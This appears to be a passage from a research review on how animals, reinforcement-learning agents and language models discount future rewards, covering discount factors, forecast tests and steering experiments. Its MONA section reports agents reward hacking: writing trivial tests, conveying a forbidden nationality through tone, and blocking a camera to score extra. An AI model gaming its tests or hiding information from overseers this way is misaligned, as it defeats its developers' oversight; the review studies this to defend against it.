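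Agents make related mistakes when they act. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to account for the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool. An agent might rely on outdated information or look up something it had just checked. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated over a job offer against a real deadline. Telling them at each turn how much time was left changed the outcomes, which suggests they had not been keeping track of it.

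Yet models are good at predicting how time feels to people. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 14 models and 60 people pairs of short stories about events of equal length. In one pair, a character spends the evening busy with chores in one story and watching a ceiling fan in the other. On items like this, people said the empty time would feel longer to the character in 70% of cases, and the models did so in 84%. The models reproduced every illusion that people showed, usually more strongly. Bao and Srikumar interpret this as the models predicting what would feel longer to a person, without any internal timing.

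Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026), in *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models by slowing familiar melodies until they became unrecognisable. Only seven of the 21 models recognised the melodies reliably, and those seven needed labelled examples in the prompt. The speed at which a model did best shifted with the speed of the examples, whereas in people the limits are a property of the listener.

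A model's choices between money now and money next year may have the same origin as its judgements about the ceiling fan. These choices measure how it responds to descriptions of delay. Researchers have to give it tasks with real delays to find out whether it avoids them in its own work.

### Habit and planning in one network

Researchers can damage one part of a rat's striatum to disrupt planning and another part to disrupt habits. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that current networks rarely have such separable parts, because their internal representations overlap.

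A devaluation test could still show whether an agent is acting from habit. But if the agent keeps up a useless routine, researchers usually can't switch off the habit to see whether planning takes over. Like psychiatrists who have only a patient's behaviour to go on, they must then judge whether the cause is strong habits or weak goal-directed control. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has two competing systems and that the one with the more certain predictions controls behaviour, but we can't assume that a trained agent is built this way.

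### Training text as a rival explanation

A pigeon that changes its preference as a reward gets closer did not learn to do so from written descriptions. A language model's pre-training data includes smokers' memoirs, economics textbooks and the questionnaires that researchers use to measure discounting, so the model can realistically continue a story about an impatient person before it receives any reward.

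According to what Schulz and Scheuber call the *extrapolation explanation*, a model shows a human pattern because its training text makes that response likely. They were writing about claims that a model is anxious, depressed or addicted, but the same problem arises with claims about craving or impatience. Such a claim means that something in the model's history put it into a certain state, and that this state corresponds to a process in people. Schulz and Scheuber set three criteria for accepting one.

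The *cause criterion* requires evidence that the history changed the machine. Researchers compare the machine with an otherwise identical copy without that history, over repeated runs, which they can't do with a person. They also need to show whether an ability changed or only what the machine tends to do, and a questionnaire score shows neither. Finally, they start a new conversation to see whether the change remains, which means it is in the weights, or disappears, which means it depended on the earlier text.

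Under the *alternatives criterion*, researchers must rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people. Schulz and Scheuber propose a *forecast test* for the most important of these, extrapolation. Suppose a model reads a smoker's account of withdrawal and then becomes more likely to choose $50 now over $100 in a month. The researchers show the account to at least two models from other developers, describe the choice, and ask them to predict how a person who had read the account would choose and how a language model would. They repeat the questions in several wordings and ask whether the forecasting models have encountered the study. They decide in advance how close a forecast must be to count as a match, then compare the forecasts with the change they measured.

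If the forecasts match the tested model's answers, researchers can't tell whether those answers come from a craving-like state or are just a plausible continuation of the text, since a model with such a state would give the same answers. If the forecasts miss a change that appears reliably, researchers have a reason to look inside the network for its cause. The forecasting models must come from other developers. A copy of the tested model would share its weights, so a match might reveal nothing about the public literature.

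Schulz and Scheuber tried the test on an experiment by Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues, in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower after a relaxation text. Three forecasting models, none of which recognised the study, predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's anxiety score fell more after the relaxation text than any forecast had predicted.

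The forecast test won't work for a state that training has put into the weights, because there is no passage to show the forecasting models. Researchers can instead use a *told copy*, which is the model from before the training with the training examples or a written history of the training put into its input. They measure its behaviour without training it. Suppose rewards for quick results have made a coding agent choose patches over lasting repairs. If a copy that is only told about those rewards also chooses patches, the training had the same result as a description would. If it doesn't, the training did something that the description could not. The researchers must first check that the copy can use such a description on another task, since a small model may fail to.

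Comparing a trained agent with a copy that was only told about the rewards leaves one other explanation open. Rewards may strengthen a character that the model learned from text, such as an impulsive gambler, which then produces the behaviour. Williams discusses experiments at Anthropic in which the same internal representations of emotion were active whether the emotion belonged to the AI assistant, the user or someone in a story. A representation of craving might likewise describe a character. The difference matters in practice because behaviour that depends on a character should change when a prompt introduces a different one, while an effect of the reward schedule should not.

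Applying the *correspondence criterion* means identifying which human process the state resembles, and the history of learned helplessness shows why this is hard. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs that had received uncontrollable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. For decades psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. But passivity might be the default response to prolonged shock, and animals might learn to suppress it when they have control. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

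In 2005, Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats during sessions in which the rats could stop shocks by turning a wheel. The rats learned to do this, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, a result that only the theory of default passivity predicts.

A study of hyperbolic discounting in a language model would need a similar experiment. Enke and colleagues' theory that people misjudge delayed payments predicts that the curve becomes more hyperbolic when the amounts are written as sums, whereas a mixture of discount rates gives no reason to expect this change. However, forecasting models may have encountered that theory in their training data, and Schulz and Scheuber don't count a match if the forecasts predicted it. They accept that this rule may discard some true matches, and they haven't measured how often it does.

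### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or produced a comparable state in one. Eleven studies fully met the cause criterion. Another 25 met it in part, mostly because they compared identical copies but measured only a score or an output.

No study of models trained on text used a test to rule out extrapolation, and none ran a forecast or a told copy. In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation. In 12 of those, a description, an instruction or a change to the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. For example, a study of chatbots playing a slot machine used some prompts that mentioned possible hidden patterns.

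Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. One compared two theories of disorganised speech in psychosis, and neither theory alone explained the results. Another compared theories of depression, but counted symptoms afterwards instead of working out in advance what each theory predicted.

The third was Schulz's own *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), which adapted the helplessness experiments. In each of 16 pairs, two identical copies of a small language model took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. Both copies then learned a new task, and the copy that had been in control learned it faster in every pair. No text in the input described helplessness or control, so this is a much better design than a story followed by a questionnaire, although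 it still lacked a told copy.

Two language models coded the audit's studies, and no person checked their coding, although the models classified 41 of the 43 the same way. The search relied largely on psychiatric terms, so it probably missed relevant work in machine learning. A study that failed a criterion isn't necessarily bad. Eleven of the studies were about AI safety, where researchers mainly want to know whether a model behaves dangerously, even if its behaviour has no human parallel. But anyone who wants to use research on craving to predict what will change a model's behaviour needs the parallel to hold.

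### Agents that have read nothing

Agents that learn only by trial and error, without any training on text, avoid the extrapolation problem. Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues found in 2022 that such agents learned a task worse if they had relied too heavily on their earliest experiences. The agents could not have picked up this pattern from text about people. Schulz and Scheuber recommend running the same reward experiment on a language model and on a model that has never seen language. If both change in the same way, a character learned from text can't fully explain the change.

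Even then, the result would show only that a certain process is *sufficient* to produce the human pattern in that agent. The result would be more persuasive if nobody had designed the agent to work that way. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulated agent made hyperbolic choices without learning from human writing, but they gave it the mixture of discount factors that produced those choices.

### The case for comparing them

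Computer scientists have already produced one theory of learning that turned out to describe the brain. Temporal-difference learning was an algorithm for years before anyone matched it to recordings of dopamine neurons. It grew out of a model of animal conditioning, so it wasn't wholly independent of psychology, but experimenters could test its predictions, as Steinberg and colleagues did in a blocking experiment.

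The comparison has a solid basis for agents trained by temporal-difference learning. But training for most language models applies a single error to every token of an attempt. That error doesn't move back step by step from the reward to the cue, so we can't assume that cues acquire value in a language model in the same way.

Language models may nevertheless develop something closer to the dopamine signal. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such a signal in models solving problems. The researchers split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete it many times from each break to estimate the expected reward at that point. If the chance of a correct answer rises from 40% to 80% over a paragraph, the prediction error is 0.4 with no discounting (γ = 1). They then trained a small program called a probe to read this error from the network's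 activity, and report that a small set of neurons encodes it.

A probe can show that a network contains information about whether a solution is going better or worse than expected, but not that the network learns from it. The evidence that dopamine drives learning is stronger because researchers triggered dopamine bursts in rats, and the rats learned something new. A comparable test would artificially activate the neurons that carry this information while a model works, and check whether the model then repeats what it had just done.

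## How far ahead does reinforcement learning train an agent to look?

Engineers build a trained agent's discounting into its objective, whereas researchers have to estimate a rat's discounting from its choices or its neurons. Besides the discount factor γ, the length of an episode, a penalty on long answers and the timing of rewards can make an agent favour a nearer reward or a more distant one.

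### A near reward or a far one

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a reward of 1, two steps away, or right to a reward of 3, twelve steps away. The episode ends when it reaches either. After discounting, going left is worth γ² and going right is worth 3γ¹². The two are equal when

3γ¹⁰ = 1, which gives γ = (1/3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.896.

Training should teach the agent to go left if γ is below 0.896 and right if γ is above it. Other settings can change the choice too:

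| Training settings | Value of left | Value of right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.43 | Left |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.62 | Right |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| γ = 1, episode stops after 10 steps | 1 | 0 | Left |
| γ = 1, penalty of 0.25 per step | 0.5 | 0 | Left |
| γ = 0.85, bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right | 0.72 | 0.91 | Right |

If the episode stops after ten steps, the agent never receives the reward of 3 during training, so it learns to go left. Someone who looked only at γ, which is still 1, would think the training had favoured perfect patience.

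A penalty on each step also favours the nearer reward, but it subtracts a fixed amount, whereas a discount removes a fraction. If both rewards were ten times larger, the agent would still switch at a γ of 0.896, but the penalty needed to make it go left would rise from 0.2 per step to 2.

Rewards along the way can make up for a low γ, as the bonus does here, but they can also distract an agent from the goal. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game that rewarded an agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

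### What language models usually get

Language models are usually trained without discounting (γ = 1), and one final score applies equally to every token of an attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how long these attempts have become. An easy maths problem takes about 500 tokens, while a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. Agents that use tools often produce over 100,000 tokens across dozens of turns. Attempts in one set-up for training software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

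In principle, this objective trains the agent to look ahead to the end of the episode, but the score carries little information about which steps mattered. Zhang points out that one wrong command in the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the learning signal weakens as tasks get longer. If a task has n parts, the agent solves each with probability p, and the only reward comes at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p^(n/2). With p at 0.9, an agent completes a ten-part task 35% of the time and a fifty-part task 0.5% of the time, and the ratio is about eight times lower for the longer task. An agent may therefore fail to learn a long task even though its objective gives the final reward full weight.

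Fu and colleagues address this problem by rewarding progress. They use a language model to list the intermediate results in a reference solution, then reward each segment of an attempt for the new results it reaches. An attempt that reaches the final answer gets credit for every intermediate result, including any it skipped. The agent therefore can't get more reward by collecting intermediate results than by finishing, and the best policy is the same as with one final reward. On maths problems that the agent almost never solved, this method improved its performance, while training on the final reward alone did not.

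Agents that use temporal-difference learning can also spread credit by using each prediction error to correct the values of recent steps. The correction is multiplied by γλ for each step back, so with γ at 0.95 and λ (lambda) at 0.8, the value from ten steps earlier gets about 6% of it. In simple cases, λ affects how quickly a learner connects an action with a distant reward, but not the value it eventually settles on.

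Many developers also discourage long answers. ThinkPrune, one of the methods Yang and colleagues describe, gives no reward to answers over a length limit and lowers that limit during training. Another, DAPO, applies a penalty that grows as an answer runs further past a threshold. Such penalties could make a coding agent choose a quick patch because the lasting repair takes more text to write. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the agent gives little weight to what happens next year.

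### Why engineers choose a low γ

Engineers often discount future rewards for reasons unrelated to when they want the reward. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) explain in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that discounting reduces the noise and estimation errors that come from distant rewards. Temporal-difference training can become unstable and slow when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

To see why, suppose the reward at every step includes random noise with a variance of 1, independent of the noise at other steps. Over an endless task, the variance of the return is

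1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ... = 1/(1 − γ²).

If the noise in each reward is independent and has the same variance, the variance of the discounted sum of future rewards is 1/(1 − γ²) times that of a single reward, where γ is the discount factor. This ratio is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. If an action affects only the next few rewards, raising γ therefore adds much more noise but gives the learner almost no more information about that action.

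A lower γ can therefore help an agent earn more in total, even when its designers care equally about every reward. In one experiment in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, simulated agents were trained with ten different discount factors to collect 40 items in a grid, each worth 1. Agents collected the most with a γ of about 0.94 when the items were tightly clustered, and about 0.97 when they were more spread out. In another task, with one large reward at a distant goal, the best effective horizons were between 32 and 512 steps. Engineers may therefore choose a low γ only because it trains well.

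### Learning with several discount factors

An agent can have more than one discount factor γ. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulated agent discounted hyperbolically because it combined many learners that each discounted exponentially. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues did something similar with a deep neural network in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). For each action, the network estimates a separate value for each of several discount factors. A weighted sum of these values approximates the action's hyperbolically discounted value, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum.

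They first tested this in a simple world where the agent chooses a path and follows it to the end. Longer paths give larger rewards. The fourth gives 4 after 16 steps, and the fifth gives 5 after 25. The agent may die at any step, and the risk varies between attempts without the agent knowing it. Sozou showed that hyperbolic weights suit this kind of uncertainty. With these weights, the agent's estimates of the paths' values were almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ. However, the advantage nearly disappeared when they drew the risks from a different distribution than the agent assumed. The error was then 0.235 with hyperbolic weights and 0.266 with the best single γ.

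Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and the combined agent performed better than Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned the same range of values and acted on a single γ did about as well. The improvement apparently came from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, and choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting added little.

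Moghimi and colleagues object that this agent measures every delay from the present. Suppose a 20-step corridor leads to the fork and the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step. At the corridor's entrance, the reward of 1 is 22 steps away and worth 1/23, or 0.04, while the reward of 3 is 32 steps away and worth 3/33, or 0.09. At the fork, they are worth 0.33 and 0.23. The agent therefore favours the larger reward at the entrance but turns towards the smaller one at the fork.

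Moghimi and colleagues' agent tracks elapsed time and keeps using the discount weights that applied at the start, so it would still go right. In their experiments, which included Atari games, it outperformed Fedus and colleagues' method. Both methods discount hyperbolically, so a hyperbolic training discount doesn't by itself make an agent reverse its earlier choice.

More recent agents can learn which horizon to use. The main agent in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* has ten discount factors and a small network that sets the weight of each one in each state. The researchers trained it on three tasks in succession. It mostly found suitable horizons for the first two, but favoured unsuitable ones in the third in about half of the runs. No single γ describes such an agent, because its weighting of later rewards can change from state to state.

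### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Engineers may also shorten an agent's horizon for safety. Agents sometimes learn *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way their designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action preparing for a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the incentive for such preparation.

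The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training adjusts each action using only the reward for that action, as if γ were 0. To encourage useful long-term behaviour, an overseer (a person or another AI system) judges how much the action is likely to help later on, and this approval becomes part of the reward:

reward for an action = immediate reward + approval

At the fork, an agent with a γ of 0 and no approval has no reason to prefer either direction, because the first step earns nothing. If the overseer gives an approval of 0.5 for stepping right and 0.1 for stepping left, the agent learns to go right. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that earns reward several steps later.

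Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same information. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower training reward, but its programs did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

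In the second setting, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

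The ordinary agent scored higher than that. Its summaries didn't mention nationality, but their tone conveyed it. For instance, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and was unaffected by the change. The researchers had also penalised any mention of nationality, but this probably wasn't why the ordinary agent hid it, because the agent still used tone in one run where they rewarded such mentions by mistake.

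In the third setting, an agent in a small grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in two. The researchers varied how many steps of future reward counted in training. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in one box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but at some horizons it still did so without learning to block the camera.

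*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original team's released data for a neural-network version, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA training. With MONA, it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent stopped doing so. MONA therefore removes the reward for hacking, rather than just making the agent less likely to discover the hack.

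### What MONA costs

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and decisions depended on nationality again.

An overseer's predictions are also hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with approval from simple trained models. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have avoided the hack only because it had learned so little.

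Even with good approval, an agent trained this way will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it has no incentive to learn a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

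MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It can also fail to prevent hacks that take several steps, since an action that is rewarded immediately may happen to set up a later hack. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most of their hacks. That advice will need revisiting as agents become more capable.

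### What the training horizon leaves open

Suppose training with γ at 0.95 has taught the agent to go right every time at the fork. It may have learned to discount rewards by 5% per step, to turn right at this fork, or to go for the larger number. Any of the three would earn the same return in training.

A new fork could help distinguish them. If the reward of 3 is now 40 steps away, it is worth 0.39 at a γ of 0.95, while the nearer reward is still worth 0.90. An agent that discounts by 5% per step will go left, and one that pursues the larger number will go right. Swapping the two sides would show whether the agent always turns right. Until someone runs such tests, we know which choice training reinforced but not which rule the agent uses.

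The answer is even less certain for language models because they begin reinforcement learning with tendencies from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs. Training a model to predict one step ahead can thus produce behaviour organised over many steps. They also warn that a model may pursue hacks that reinforcement learning doesn't encourage if those hacks suit a character its developers have given it.

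We therefore can't infer from a coding agent's training settings how it would weigh savings this week against savings next year. Researchers have to offer it that choice to find out.

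## Do language models discount the future as people do?

Psychologists usually measure discounting by asking people questions, such as whether they would rather have $40 today or $60 in 50 days. Since 2023, researchers have put the same questions to dozens of language models, with results that range from extreme impatience to more patience than most people show.

### From answers to a discount rate

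Under the hyperbolic formula, A/(1 + kD), someone who finds $40 today and $60 in 50 days equally attractive must have

k = (60/40 − 1)/50 = 0.01 per day.

Anyone who takes the $40 has a k above the break-even value, and anyone who waits has a k below it. A questionnaire contains many such choices, each with a different break-even value, and the researcher picks the k consistent with the most answers. A widely used questionnaire by Kirby and colleagues has 27 questions.

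Language models are often biased towards whichever option comes first, so researchers swap the order in half of the questions. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so researchers may repeat the question 20 or 100 times and record how often the model chooses the later sum. The model's indifference point is the later sum that it chooses half of the time.

### Impatient early models

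Goli and Singh (2023), in *Exploring the Influence of Language on Time-Reward Perceptions in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They had it choose between 1,000 units of play money in one month and a larger amount between one month and three years later, with yearly interest rates of 5% to 200%. Across 22 languages, GPT-3.5 chose to wait only 22% of the time. It waited 37% of the time in Malay and 7% in Russian. It also waited slightly more often in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose speakers can use the present tense for future events and, according to earlier research, save more.

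GPT-3.5 seems to have favoured the earlier payment however large the later one was. A high discount rate doesn't explain these answers, because anyone who discounts should wait more often as the interest rate rises, and GPT-3.5 did not.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus*, fitted hyperbolic curves to several models' choices over delays from one month to 50 years. All of the models discounted more steeply than people. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or up to 30 times as much after a number of months. A hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. In people, much of this pattern comes from mistakes in valuing delayed payments. Such mistakes explain the models' pattern less well, because larger models generally make fewer mistakes in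 arithmetic. Larger models may instead have learned more about how people choose.

### Newer models and market interest rates

More recent models look patient. On the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found values of k below 0.005 per day for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. Someone with a k of 0.013 needs about $178 in two months to give up $100 today, while someone with a k of 0.005 needs only $130. Written reasoning made a model with 4 billion weights less patient and one with 8 billion weights more patient.

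In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later. For each model, they found the yearly interest rate that best matched its choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models' choices followed a single rate quite closely, and varying the user's name among 36 options hardly changed the results.

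Some models required a higher rate for short delays than for long ones:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

An exponential discounter requires the same rate at every delay, and GPT-5 comes close to that. The high one-month rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro may reflect present bias or, as Fish and colleagues point out, a fixed cost of waiting. A model that discounted at 5% a year and required an extra 60 cents for keeping track of a future payment would make choices implying rates of 12.1%, 6.2%, 5.6% and 5.1% for the four delays, much like GPT-4o's. Gemini 3 Pro once recommended $100 now over $105 in a month partly because the extra $5 didn't justify the mental effort.

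These rates are far below those from the 27 questions. The lowest k that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report for a model is an eighth of the human figure, and even at that k, the model would require about $110 in two months to give up $100 today. At 5% a year, $101 would be enough. The two studies used different models and different wording, and either difference could explain the gap.

Newer models aren't always more patient than older ones. The discount rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, but rose from 7.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Fish and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025, so later models may differ.

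### Choosing money that comes too late

A patient-looking answer is little evidence of patience unless the model understands what waiting involves. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this understanding with their deadline question, in which only the smaller, sooner sum can arrive in time. They asked each of 30 models 960 versions of the investment question.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model studied most closely, picked the sum that would arrive after the deadline 47% to 53% of the time. Its answers depended on the order of the options and almost not at all on whether the later sum was $100,000 or $500,000. When the question had no deadline, it made the same choice whichever option came first. It therefore passed a common test for a stable preference but failed to work out from a date that a sum would arrive too late.

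Only leading commercial models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, answered correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seem to have reached that score by using a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines. The discount rate k fitted to many other models' answers may reflect a habit of answering as much as any weighing of delay.

### Searching for a job

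Few decisions about time are choices between two sums of money paid on different dates. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, instead uses a standard problem from labour economics. The language model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. It can accept the offer and earn that wage permanently, or refuse and wait for another. The worker also has a small chance of dying each day.

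The lowest wage a worker accepts reveals a discount factor. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and every offer is either $100 or $200, with equal probability. Leaving out the risk of death, accepting $100 is worth 100/(1 − γ). A worker who refuses gets $50 today and expects an average wage of $150 from tomorrow, if they would accept either offer then. The two choices are equal when

100/(1 − γ) = 50 + γ × 150/(1 − γ), which gives γ = 0.5.

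A worker with a γ below 0.5 per day takes the $100, and one with a higher γ holds out for $200.

Cook and colleagues ran this task mainly on open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The average estimates of γ mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8 per day, a reward ten days away keeps about 11% of its value, so these models look far more impatient than those that accepted 5% a year.

However, the instructions told the models to maximise their lifetime income. A worker who followed them would discount only for the risk of death, so the low estimates probably reflect a failure to work out the value of waiting. Other results fit that explanation. Nearly all models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit they already received. The risk of death had no statistically significant effect on the lowest accepted wage in seven of eight models, although a higher risk should make a worker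 less choosy. Many of the lowest accepted wages matched no discount factor γ. Gemma 3, the most consistent model, had a clear lowest wage in 1,080 trials, and 874 of those wages matched some γ, compared with only 324 of 758 for Phi 4 Reasoning.

The estimates also changed with the problem's description. When Cook and colleagues presented the same problem as the sale of a financial asset, the estimated γ fell by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and rose by 0.38 for Phi 4. They changed the wording because many models identified the original as a textbook problem and might have been reproducing a memorised solution.

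A model can make coherent choices without discounting the future as people do. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues report in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) that reasoning before answering made models' choices more coherent on general tests of rationality. Even with reasoning, though, they found that models had only a limited sense that money loses value over time. A model that ignored delay would have a discount rate (k) of zero, so it would look perfectly patient on a questionnaire.

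### Finding the preference inside the network

A model whose answers are this sensitive to wording may not have anything inside it that corresponds to a time preference. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the activity it receives from the layer below. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the layers that affect the model's choices, using activation patching. They ran Qwen3-4B on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how much the choice shifted. A large shift means that the component helps produce the choice.

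This method and three others all pointed to layers 17 to 35, in the middle and upper part of the network. The most important single component was in the part of layer 24 that moves information between words. A probe trained to distinguish short-term from long-term text reached its highest accuracy, 99%, at layer 26.

The model represented the time horizon and the choice differently. While it was reading the question, its activity separated horizons ranging from seconds to centuries. At the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's own, the activity fell into two groups, one for each choice. Many of the same layers also carried information about things other than time, since a probe could detect from them how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far.

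The researchers then tested whether they could change the model's choice by steering, which means adding a pattern of activity associated with long-term answers as the model runs. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term over a short-term answer by about 3.4. Subtracting the pattern made short-term answers more likely. Steering had little effect at layer 26, where the probe had worked best, so a preference isn't necessarily easiest to change at the layer where it is easiest to detect.

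Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried steering on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They built the pattern from pairs of answers to planning questions, such as one about the next 30 days and one about the next ten years. They then applied it to a task they had not used to build it, in which a user asks whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years.

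Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times as large as the earlier one, averaged across delays, before the model was as likely to recommend waiting as taking the earlier sum. Steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. At a delay of ten years, the later sum had to be more than 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering. Steering with random patterns of the same size had smaller effects that did not consistently favour either choice.

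Steering had the largest effect when delays were long. This suggests that it changed how the model responded to delay, since a general push towards the later option should have affected choices with short delays too. But the pattern may capture more than time, since long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, as Mráz and Shenk note. The strongest intervention was also large compared with the model's normal activity.

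The same steering affected Qwen3-32B's performance on a planning test, in which it wrote travel itineraries that had to make practical sense. The model passed more of the checks with moderate long-term steering and fewer with short-term steering. Very strong long-term steering made the plans worse again. A model's time preference and how far ahead it plans may therefore depend on some of the same internal processes, or long-term steering may simply encourage more careful answers.

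Time preference also seems tied to risk preference. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, steered several models along a direction found using choices about lotteries. Making a model more willing to take risks lowered its discount rate, and making it more cautious raised the rate. This would make sense if the models treated a delayed reward as one that might never arrive. Leng and Nguyen report the opposite correlation in people, who tend to be more patient if they are more cautious.

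Steering is less reliable in harder tasks. In the job search, Cook and colleagues could move Phi 4's estimated γ across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but steering had no effect on Gemma 3.

### Advice, prediction or preference?

A model that recommends taking $100 now loses nothing if it is wrong, because it doesn't wait for the later sum and has no use for either amount. The prompts also assigned the models different roles. GPT-3.5 played a survey participant, the models in the *EconEvals* study chose for a user, Qwen3-32B gave advice, and the models in the job search played a worker. There is no reason to expect the same discount rate in all four roles.

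A model's answers are good evidence about the advice it will give. Someone deciding whether to take a pension as a lump sum might follow a model's recommendation, and a model that requires a 25% annual return to wait will recommend something different from one that requires 5%. But a user can easily override the default. When Fish and colleagues specified an interest rate between 1% and 20%, the models they tested chose in line with it at least 94% of the time. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that reasoning models chose later rewards when a prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

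A language model's answers may also be predictions of what a person would say. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, so a model can evidently reproduce human preferences about things it will never experience.

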